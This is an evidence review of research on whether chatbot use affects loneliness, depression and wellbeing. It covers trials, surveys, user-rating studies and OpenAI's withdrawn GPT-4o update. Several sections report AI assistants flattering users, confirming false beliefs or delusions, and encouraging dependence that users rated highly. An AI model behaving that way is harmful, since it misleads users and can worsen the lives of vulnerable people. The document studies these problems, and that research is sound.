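Researchers can survey the same people several times to check whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in mood. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with over 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they surveyed people four times, at four-month intervals, and that 979 people answered every time. Between 26% and 30% had recently used chatbots socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice about life decisions.

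People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people whose use had increased then tended to feel more isolated. Loneliness and chatbot use therefore seem to increase each other. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but greater use didn't predict feeling less connected.

The evidence that distress drives chatbot use is therefore stronger here than the evidence that use causes distress, which depends on a single question about isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their design also can't exclude a third cause that affects chatbot use quickly and loneliness slowly. They found that major events such as moving house or a breakup didn't predict more chatbot use, but people's lives can also get worse gradually.

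Researchers can also look for changes around the time people start using a companion. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that analysed Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app, and by comparison groups. Replika users' posts came to focus more on relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In separate interviews, 18 users of AI companions often described turning to them when they were lonely, grieving or had been through a breakup. If the Replika users on Reddit also turned to the app at such times, their posts might have become sadder without it, and a comparison group is only useful if its members were going through something similar. Some people may also have become more willing to write about feelings they already had.

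### Trials with companion chatbots

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot is the most reliable way to rule out reverse causation. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a companion every day or to play word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study had 183 participants, and in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

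With 183 people, the trial could probably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It is good evidence against large effects on typical new users over three weeks, but it can't rule out small effects, or large effects on a minority. Researchers also told people to use the companion, and those people may have less reason to become attached to it than someone who downloads one after a breakup.

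Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, measured people's loneliness before and after a session with a companion, and compared the change with that in people who talked to another person, watched online videos or did nothing. They also ran a seven-day experiment, and they conclude that companions make people less lonely. This fits with the finding that lonely people use companions more, since relief from a bad feeling gives people a reason to return. But relief in the minutes after a conversation, or over a week, doesn't show how companions affect someone's friendships over a year.

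The result can also depend on what people would have done instead. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), participants spent two weeks messaging a supportive chatbot called Sam, messaging a randomly chosen first-year university student, or writing a short daily journal entry. The researchers designed Sam using findings about what makes relationships work, but messaging it didn't bring the same psychological benefits as messaging the student. For someone who could text another person, Sam would be a poor substitute. Many people who use chatbots at night don't have anyone willing to text with them, and for them the journal is the more realistic comparison.

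### Taking ChatGPT away

These trials gave a chatbot to people, most of whom had not chosen to use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI assistants away from existing users, as the experiments with Facebook and Instagram did with those platforms. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 websites that offer AI assistants. Half the participants had to stay off AI for 14 days, and the other half for one day.

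People in the 14-day group became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt they had more social support. Two weeks after the restriction ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Some 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't using it for company. Zhao and colleagues think assistants take over small requests that would otherwise have led to contact with someone. During the two weeks, people asked relatives for recipes and tried out ideas on colleagues. In their written answers, about 8% of the group mentioned turning to other people for something they would have got from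 AI.

This is the clearest evidence so far that, in ordinary use, a chatbot can fulfill users' requests without improving their wellbeing. For example, a recipe from ChatGPT can be as good as one from a user's mother, and arrive sooner. The log records a success, but the user has missed a phone call with her that would have done them some good. Each missed call is trivial, and the user probably wouldn't rate the answer lower because of it.

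The trial found no significant change in emotional state or broader measures of wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues note that other studies over similar periods have also found little change, including one by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) on AI that seeks a relationship with its users. But the trial's researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so they would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook (0.06).

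There are also reasons to be careful about the loneliness result. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one less than $6. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be biased. The researchers adjusted for this with several statistical methods and got similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected a richer social life and reported one.

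People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the time they spent on AI each day made no difference (0.002). If this result holds up, daily minutes are a poor guide to which users an assistant is making lonelier. Someone who has used it a little each day for years may have stopped asking other people for help without noticing.

### Chatbots built to treat depression

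The results are better for chatbots designed as treatment. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell after four weeks by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points.

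A difference of about 3.5 points is large enough to matter to patients, and reverse causation can't explain it. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so some of the difference could come from Therabot users expecting to get better, or from simply having something to talk to. Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations and clinicians monitored its messages, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT would have the same effect.

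*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, also published in *NEJM AI*, tested whether the AI app Flourish could help students before they became ill. Over six weeks, 486 undergraduates at three American institutions either had access to the app or waited for it. Those with access reported more positive feelings, greater resilience and less loneliness. Flourish offers short wellbeing exercises, and a student who does them and closes the app has used it as intended. The trial was with students in general, so it doesn't show what the app would do for someone with severe depression.

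Studies of the mental health chatbot Ash are the main evidence that more engagement can go with better outcomes. Its maker, Slingshot AI, took part in this research, and neither study below had a control group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. By ten weeks, their depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for any treatment. Participants who engaged more tended to have better outcomes, but 57% of participants fell into a group that the researchers classed as not responding.

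In the Therabot trial, the group that used Therabot improved by 6.1 points, and the waiting-list group improved by 2.6 points without it. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a month later anyway. Without this control group, Heinz and colleagues could have credited Therabot with all 6.1 points.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) examined different kinds of engagement with Ash among 1,284 new users. After four weeks, average life satisfaction had risen from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and people were sleeping a little better and leaving home slightly more often. Among people with the same starting life satisfaction, those who used Ash on more days had higher life satisfaction at the end, by about 0.27 points for every ten extra days. The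 number of sessions and total minutes also predicted improvement, but the number of messages did not.

These associations are real but small. Days of use explained about 1% of the remaining variation in life satisfaction. Reverse causation could also make Ash look more helpful than it is, because someone who is starting to feel better may find it easier to keep up a new routine. The study included only people who filled in the app's questionnaire after four weeks, so it left out anyone who felt worse and deleted Ash before then. Excluding those people would make any product look better, whatever its effects.

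Still, it would be wrong to dismiss the Ash results and accept the opposite finding from the OpenAI and MIT trial, because people chose how much to use the chatbot in both. Heavy use may mean different things in different products, so a company can't assume that a correlation between use and wellbeing in one product holds in another. A person who opens Ash every day may be working on a problem, as someone who attends every therapy session usually is, while a person who talks to ChatGPT for far longer than a study requires may have nobody else to talk to.

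### Which studies can tell the explanations apart

The designs differ in how much they can rule out.

| Design | Example | Does it rule out distress driving use? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey | *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* | No | All three explanations |
| Repeated surveys | Folk and Dunn | Partly, by showing which changed first | A third cause that affects both |
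| Random assignment to kinds of chatbot | Fang and colleagues | Yes for the kind, no for the amount | Whether any chatbot is better than none |
| Random assignment to a chatbot or something else | Guingrich and Graziano | Yes | Effects on people who would have chosen it themselves |
| Taking access away at random | Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Effects on people who would refuse to stop |

Random assignment also deals with causes that could affect both chatbot use and wellbeing, such as a job loss or a divorce, because they are about equally likely in each group. To learn how the amount of use affects wellbeing, researchers would have to randomise the amount, for instance by limiting some people to 20 minutes a day. The OpenAI and MIT trial set a minimum but no maximum, so its most worrying result remains a correlation.

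### People who are already depressed

None of these studies randomly assigned people with depression to use an ordinary assistant or go without one. The Therabot trial included people with depression, but it tested a treatment. In the ChatGPT deactivation trial, Zhao and colleagues did not report separate results for people with depression, and the small number of participants would have made such results hard to interpret. In the American survey, about 26% of adults scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. If the same was true of the trial's 625 participants, some 165 would have reached that score, or about 80 in each group. With so few people, the researchers could have reliably detected only an effect of over 0.4 standard deviations, four times the effect on loneliness they found overall.

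An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects in different groups. Suppose 20% of an assistant's users are depressed, and it lowers their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations while raising everyone else's by 0.075. The average effect is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0, so a trial would find no average effect. The average would also be zero if the assistant helped depressed users and harmed everyone else by the same amounts. A finding of no effect on people in general is therefore weak evidence about whether the assistant helps or harms depressed users.

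There are conflicting reasons to expect depressed people to respond differently. The people who gave up ChatGPT became less lonely partly because they asked friends and relatives for help. Someone who thinks they are a burden might not ask anyone. If Clara, the depressed user who asked for help booking a doctor's appointment, lost access to her assistant, she might phone her sister, in which case the assistant had been keeping her from company. Or she might give up on seeing a doctor, because the assistant was one of the few sources of help she would use.

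Taking support away from depressed people to find out would also raise ethical problems, especially for those who have told only a chatbot how they feel. Researchers could instead give some depressed users a version that encourages them to contact other people, leave the rest with the usual version, and compare their symptoms after two or three months. This would show whether changing the assistant could help them, though not whether they would be better off without one.

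## Evidence on user ratings and later wellbeing

Ratings might be a better guide to users' wellbeing than minutes or return visits, because a thumbs-up shows that someone judged a reply favorably, while the other two show only that they used the product. But most people rate a reply within seconds, and its effects on their life may take weeks to appear. To find out whether early approval predicts later wellbeing, researchers would have to record what people thought of a reply, measure their wellbeing later, and know how they would have fared with a different reply. Each existing study does part of this.

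### What Claude users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real ratings, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. They call this disempowerment potential. A conversation had severe potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, or if the user left moral judgments or many of their decisions to Claude. The study did not measure wellbeing.

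The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Users had usually asked for what Claude gave them, such as a verdict on whether a partner was manipulative or a finished message to an ex. Where false beliefs were at stake, Claude more often agreed with something the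 user already believed than made something up.

Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of potential. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't just that people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

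Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. A user might report having sent the message Claude wrote, and add "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In these transcripts, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had acted against their values or taken on value judgments that weren't theirs, but it stayed above average when they had come to believe something false.

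The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks that people approve at first and regret it later. The researchers recognised many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude that they regret sending a message is unlikely to rate the conversation highly. The result therefore doesn't show how often approval turns into regret, which researchers could measure only by following the same users over time. Suppose 100 people give a thumbs-up to a message Claude has drafted, 30 later regret sending it, and three come back to say so. The company would have 100 good ratings and would know about only three of the 30 regrets.

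The finding about false beliefs shows a more basic limit of ratings, which is that users can only mark an assistant down for harm they notice. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on them will probably be grateful to an assistant that agrees. Similarly, a depressed user who suspects that their friends are tired of them may rate a conversation as unusually honest if the assistant helps them build a case for this.

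Sharma and colleagues list other limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it is unclear which reply the user liked. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers examined each conversation separately and studied only Claude.

The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, which is different from low wellbeing. They point out that someone can understand their situation, know what they value and act on it, and still lack the close friendships they want. A person with depression could be in that position and be badly off without being disempowered at all. Conversely, a user with flattering false beliefs might feel wonderful, which a hedonist would have to count as good for them.

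### What a preference model rewards

If people favour replies with disempowerment potential, a preference model trained on human choices might score those replies higher. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking for confirmation of a doubtful claim, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced such an answer.

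For each of the 360 prompts, they generated 32 replies and had another model judge whether each was disempowering. They then used best-of-*N* sampling, in which the preference model scores *N* replies and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. A larger *N* puts more pressure on the replies to please the preference model. If a share *p* of replies to a prompt are disempowering, the chance that the chosen reply is disempowering depends on what the preference model favours:

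| Preference model | Chance that the chosen reply is disempowering | With *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids disempowering replies | *p*^*N* | 6% |
| Indifferent to disempowerment | *p* | 50% |
| Always picks disempowering replies | 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* | 94% |

With the real preference model, much as with the indifferent one, the rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially as *N* rose. This is better than the thumbs data might suggest, but it also means training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not reliably discourage such replies. An unchanged average could also hide opposite effects on different prompts.

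The prompts were artificial and deliberately provocative, so the test gives little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The judging model was also inconsistent, sometimes giving different grades to two replies with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that gave more weight to users' immediate approval. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising poor ideas and endorsing doubtful decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it was excessively flattering and agreeable.

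OpenAI said the following month that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An invented example shows how this could happen even if users prefer flattery only slightly, as long as they do so consistently. Suppose an honest reply scores 2.0 on the main reward and has a 70% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 1.8 and has an 80% chance. If the company adds the chance of a thumbs-up to the main score, the honest reply scores higher, at 2.7 to 2.6. If it triples the weight on thumbs, the flattering reply scores higher, at 4.2 to 4.1.

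Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings therefore misled OpenAI about its product, though nobody measured how the update affected users' wellbeing. User feedback still had some value, because it was also users who complained about the flattery. They noticed it over several days and many conversations and could describe it in words, whereas a thumbs-up records a reaction to one exchange.

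### Flattering answers and quarrels

Experiments can test whether people rate a flattering answer more highly than a critical one about the same problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do nearly 50% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

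The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each described a real past quarrel and discussed it with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those whose behaviour was endorsed felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair.

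The experiment had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to take neutral answers as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they made up with anyone or how they felt a month later. Repairing a friendship usually does people good, but some apologies are undeserved. A person with depression may already blame themselves for every quarrel, so hearing that they did nothing wrong could be both pleasant and true.

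An assistant can also flatter a depressed user in two conflicting ways. If the user writes that they ruined a friend's evening, the assistant can agree or reassure them about their behaviour. Agreeing with whatever a depressed user believes would often mean agreeing that they are a failure. Cheng and colleagues count unwarranted reassurance as sycophancy even when it contradicts what the user wrote.

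Longer exposure to sycophantic AI may make dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports this with a three-week experiment in which 1,400 American adults had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or had none. Satisfaction with one's social life is much closer to wellbeing than willingness to apologise is.

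An adviser can get high ratings without having much influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had some participants discuss a donation with an AI, some with another person and some not at all. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

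### A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

The best evidence on whether approval and wellbeing change together comes from a trial that measured both repeatedly, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. They talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

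The researchers controlled how much the AI behaved like a friend by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it generated replies. Raising the vector's multiplier from −1 to +1 shifted the same model from cold and formal to warm, chatty and inclined to talk about its own supposed feelings. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five multiplier settings, to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

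The table compares people whose AI sought a relationship with people whose AI avoided one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
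| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The measure of emotional health combined questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the measure of social health covered loneliness and contact with others. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough that a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. Participants clearly preferred one kind of AI, but they benefited no more from it than from the other kind.

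The preference also weakened, with people rating the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only four points more in the twentieth. They had grown a little tired of it and had come to like the colder version more. The lift in mood after each conversation with the relationship-seeking AI shrank by 0.12 points per session, or more than two points over the month. Companies often train models on reactions to a single conversation, before the appeal of this kind of behaviour has faded.

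How misleading a rating is depends partly on the question. A company choosing by how engaging users found the AI would have picked the friendlier version, although the two versions did not differ in rated helpfulness or in their effect on emotional health. In the first session, people liked emotional conversations more than political ones, but over the month they rated the emotional ones 4.3 points less helpful, and their emotional health ended up slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. In both comparisons, ratings of helpfulness were a better guide to emotional health than ratings of engagement or enjoyment.

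Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people could come to want an AI more while liking it less. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking AI, even as people felt less understood by it. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

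In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. But wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would show both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. For people who show this pattern, a return visit would be a poor sign of enjoyment, let alone of wellbeing.

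The trial mostly compares one AI with another, so it can't show whether a month with either is better than a month without AI. Four weeks may also be too short for some effects on friendships to appear. But the trial is good evidence that a company can make people like a product more and want more of it without improving their emotional health.

### Advice that people follow

Friendliness may be a poor test, since people could like a friendly AI without expecting it to solve anything. Advice has a clearer purpose. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Even for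 the most serious problems, the figure was 62%.

Compared with people who ignored the advice, those who followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better, and their wellbeing improved more. Both differences also appeared among people given suggestions about a hobby. Overall, people who discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group straight after the conversation (−0.09) and about the same at follow-up (−0.02, not significant).

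So asking people later doesn't entirely solve the problem with early ratings. Those who took the advice could truthfully report that they felt better, but they couldn't know whether they would have felt just as good after talking about gardening. People who act on suggestions may be the ones who are ready to change something. The study had no group without a conversation, so both kinds of chat could have helped a little or not at all. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal, but it measured this only at the time.

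Personalising the advice made a small difference. When GPT-4o had details about the person, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and wellbeing at follow-up was higher by 0.05. But people who got personalised advice did no better than the hobby group.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. In all three groups, people found the AI more useful and more competent each day, and felt closer to it. Personalisation made no significant difference to these trends.

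Ratings rose just as fast without the memory feature, so a company that saw a similar rise during a user's first week could wrongly credit a new memory feature. It might also conclude that the advice was working, but the researchers did not report a measure of wellbeing, so the rise may or may not have reflected a real benefit. After five days, people in the group without personalisation and the group whose AI had a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. No group went without AI, so this could have had another cause, but it is consistent with the finding that people became less lonely when they gave up ChatGPT.

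Flattery may not be the only reason people like AI advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies to Reddit users struggling with self-discipline. The raters weren't told which replies came from AI, and they ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human ones. The gap widened when they considered likely long-term benefit. The raters had no personal reason to want flattery, so their judgments are some evidence that the advice was good. But they were predicting its benefits, not measuring them, and in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, advice from GPT-4o brought no lasting benefit beyond that of a casual chat.

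### Whether users want to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation for their thumbs data: people may have a robust desire to defer. Patients follow doctors' advice, and many people let a partner manage the money. Someone who asks Claude to decide what to write to a landlord may have concluded, after thinking about it, that Claude will do it better. If so, their approval would reflect a considered choice, and the label "disempowerment potential" would be too pessimistic. The researchers accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, and that the harm depends on whether it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person doesn't stand behind.

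This is quite plausible for people with depression. The DSM lists trouble making decisions as a symptom, and one group of highly dependent users asked Claude things like "should I shower or eat first". Someone who has been lying in bed for an hour, unable to choose, may be right to let Claude choose for them, even if it looks from outside like an alarming loss of independence. Having to work out their own values first would only give them another task they couldn't face.

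A wish to defer best explains high ratings from users who knew what they were handing over and would still be content with the result later. It can't justify high ratings from users who ended up believing something false, because people who defer to an authority, such as a doctor, want that authority to be right. It also doesn't explain high ratings from users who sent a message and immediately felt that it wasn't theirs.

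Using an assistant can also make people want to defer to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that a 28-day trial of conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to use it for emotional support. It is hard to treat approval formed this way as independent evidence that people were right to rely on the AI. Their preference could still be sensible, since they may have discovered that the support is good.

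A user who has decided to delegate and one who is too tired to object would both give a thumbs-up, so a preference model would learn the same thing from each.

### How much of this concerns people with depression

Very little of this evidence is about depression. Sharma and colleagues had no diagnoses or questionnaire scores. They found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, and mental health problems, including depression, were among the most common reasons. Disempowerment potential was more common when users showed more signs of vulnerability. But they report the thumbs ratings for all raters together, so it isn't clear whether vulnerable users rated responses more or less favorably than others.

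Kirk and colleagues measured depression before and after the month, but they combined it with anxiety and general wellbeing. They reported results for the whole population, most of whom aren't depressed.

Luettgau and colleagues come closest, because they used a two-question depression screen and counted how many people crossed its threshold. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. This is mildly reassuring, but the study could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points, because the hobby group probably had about 250 members, of whom about 18 would have got worse. The researchers also stress that they studied a single short conversation and did not recruit patients.

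Depression could also change what a rating means. Someone who gets little pleasure from anything may give a useful answer a lukewarm rating, and someone who expects nothing to help may be grateful for any answer. People with little energy may not rate replies at all.

Clara, the depressed user in the earlier example, might be willing to rate replies. She would probably give a thumbs-up to the excuse for missing her sister's birthday lunch, because it brought immediate relief. She might give a thumbs-down to the failed attempt to book a doctor's appointment, because it left her with a phone call she couldn't face. Each rating would accurately report how she felt about the reply. But a company that trained its assistant on these ratings would reward the help that kept her at home and penalise the only attempt to get her treated.

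## Ways of measuring wellbeing in a deployed assistant

A company that wants to know how Clara is doing could ask her, or use software to look for signs of distress in what she writes. Companies also test their assistants on invented users in distress, which requires no information about Clara.

### Asking users

A company can show a questionnaire in the product, or send one to users who have agreed to take part, and match each person's answers to their usage logs. This gives it a wellbeing score to compare with the person's fulfilment rate, ratings and days of use. Phang and colleagues ran a pop-up survey of this kind in ChatGPT. It had 11 multiple-choice questions about how people saw ChatGPT, and the researchers linked each response to the user's account. A company could do the same with the PHQ-9 or the life-satisfaction item.

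Outside researchers can also link surveys to logs if users share them. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada filled in the PHQ-8 and donated their ChatGPT histories. Each person filled in the questionnaire only once, so the study could compare people with more and fewer symptoms but couldn't show whether anyone's symptoms improved.

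Symptom scales are the best-tested instruments for measuring wellbeing. When Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams validated the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire in American clinics in 2001, 88% of patients with major depression scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. Patients who answered again by phone within two days got similar scores (correlation 0.84).

One person's score is still noisy. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between two answers by the same person is *r*, the typical error in a single score is

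*σ* × √(1 − *r*)

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* reports a standard deviation of 6.37 points among users of the mental health app Ash. With a correlation of 0.84, the typical error would be about 2.5 points for one score and about 3.6 for the difference between two scores. A change of less than seven points in one user could therefore be chance. But if 1,000 users answered twice, the error in their average change would be about 0.1 points. A company could thus detect a small average effect on its users even when it couldn't tell whether Clara had improved.

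A bigger problem is that the users who answer a survey may be less depressed than those who don't. The Ash paper cites a review of eight digital health studies with more than 100,000 participants, in which the median participant stayed for 5.5 days. It also cites evidence that people who were more depressed at the start tended to drop out earlier, and that people who weren't improving stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who were. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 users are depressed, and 10% of them answer a survey, compared with 20% of the others. The company gets 20 answers from depressed users and 160 from everyone else, so it would estimate that 11% of its users are depressed when the real figure is 20%.

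Contacting people outside the product helps because it can reach those who have stopped using it, whom a pop-up in the app would miss. When Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users after about a year, 108 had stopped using it.

Some people answer carelessly. About 7% of the Ash users gave the same answer to every PHQ-9 item. The researchers also had an AI model compare scores with conversations. It found direct contradictions in 10% of all cases, and in a third of those where the person had reported minimal symptoms. The model may have made mistakes, but a very low score is clearly not always a sign that the person is well.

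Low mood also affects the answers, because it makes unhappy events easier to recall. Someone who feels low might therefore describe a fortnight with several good days as uniformly bleak. A hedonist would call this an error, because the days felt better than the person remembers. Someone who thinks wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life might accept the judgment as correct.

The wording of the PHQ-9 could produce the opposite error, missing some people who are depressed. It asks how often each problem has "bothered" the person, and someone who has stopped caring about anything might truthfully answer that their loss of interest hasn't bothered them. The people who pose the greatest problem for the desire theory could therefore also be the hardest to find with a questionnaire.

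### Classifiers that look for distress

Messages can be analysed for every user, including the majority who will never fill in a questionnaire. Phang and colleagues searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion with 25 classifiers, each of which is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five of them cover the whole conversation and test for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If the model answers yes to one of these, it then answers related questions from a list of 20, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant uses a pet name. For each user, the researchers calculated the share of conversations that got a yes to each question.

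The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. The classifiers detected support-seeking in 10.8% of conversations for people who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend, and in 21.4% for people who strongly agreed. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect how people relate to ChatGPT, but not that they detect depression.

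Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. In the trial with MIT, the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the model flagged any message in it. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of messages. The chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of *n* messages is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 10% for ten messages and 63% for 100. People who have longer conversations would then look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

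Anthropic uses a classifier on Claude.ai to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations and show a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. The classifier also responds to fictional scenarios about suicide. That makes sense for a banner, because a novelist can ignore it. But if Anthropic measured distress by counting banners, it would count the novelist as a person in crisis.

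These classifiers examine one conversation at a time, and distress may only become apparent over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. There would probably never be one about Clara, because she asks for film quizzes and polite excuses.

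### Summaries that protect privacy

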